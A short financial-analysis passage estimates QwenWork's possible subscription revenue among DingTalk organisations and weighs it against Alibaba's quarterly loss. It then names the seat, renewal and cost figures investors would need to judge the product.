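Alibaba can offer QwenWork to the more than 20 million organisations on DingTalk. If 1% of them bought five seats each at 198 yuan a month, QwenWork would bring in about 2.4 billion yuan a year, or 0.6 billion a quarter. That would be respectable for a new office product, but small beside a quarterly loss of 10.5 billion yuan.

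On the present evidence, the cheap mode does more to limit Alibaba's costs than to create paying customers. The company accounts, the merchant edition and the work customers put into connecting their own data are stronger reasons to expect a paying base. To judge this, investors would need the number of paid seats, the share that customers renew after the first year and the computing cost per seat. The number of seats alone could be misleading, because a customer that buys 100 and leaves 80 unused looks profitable until its contract comes up for renewal.
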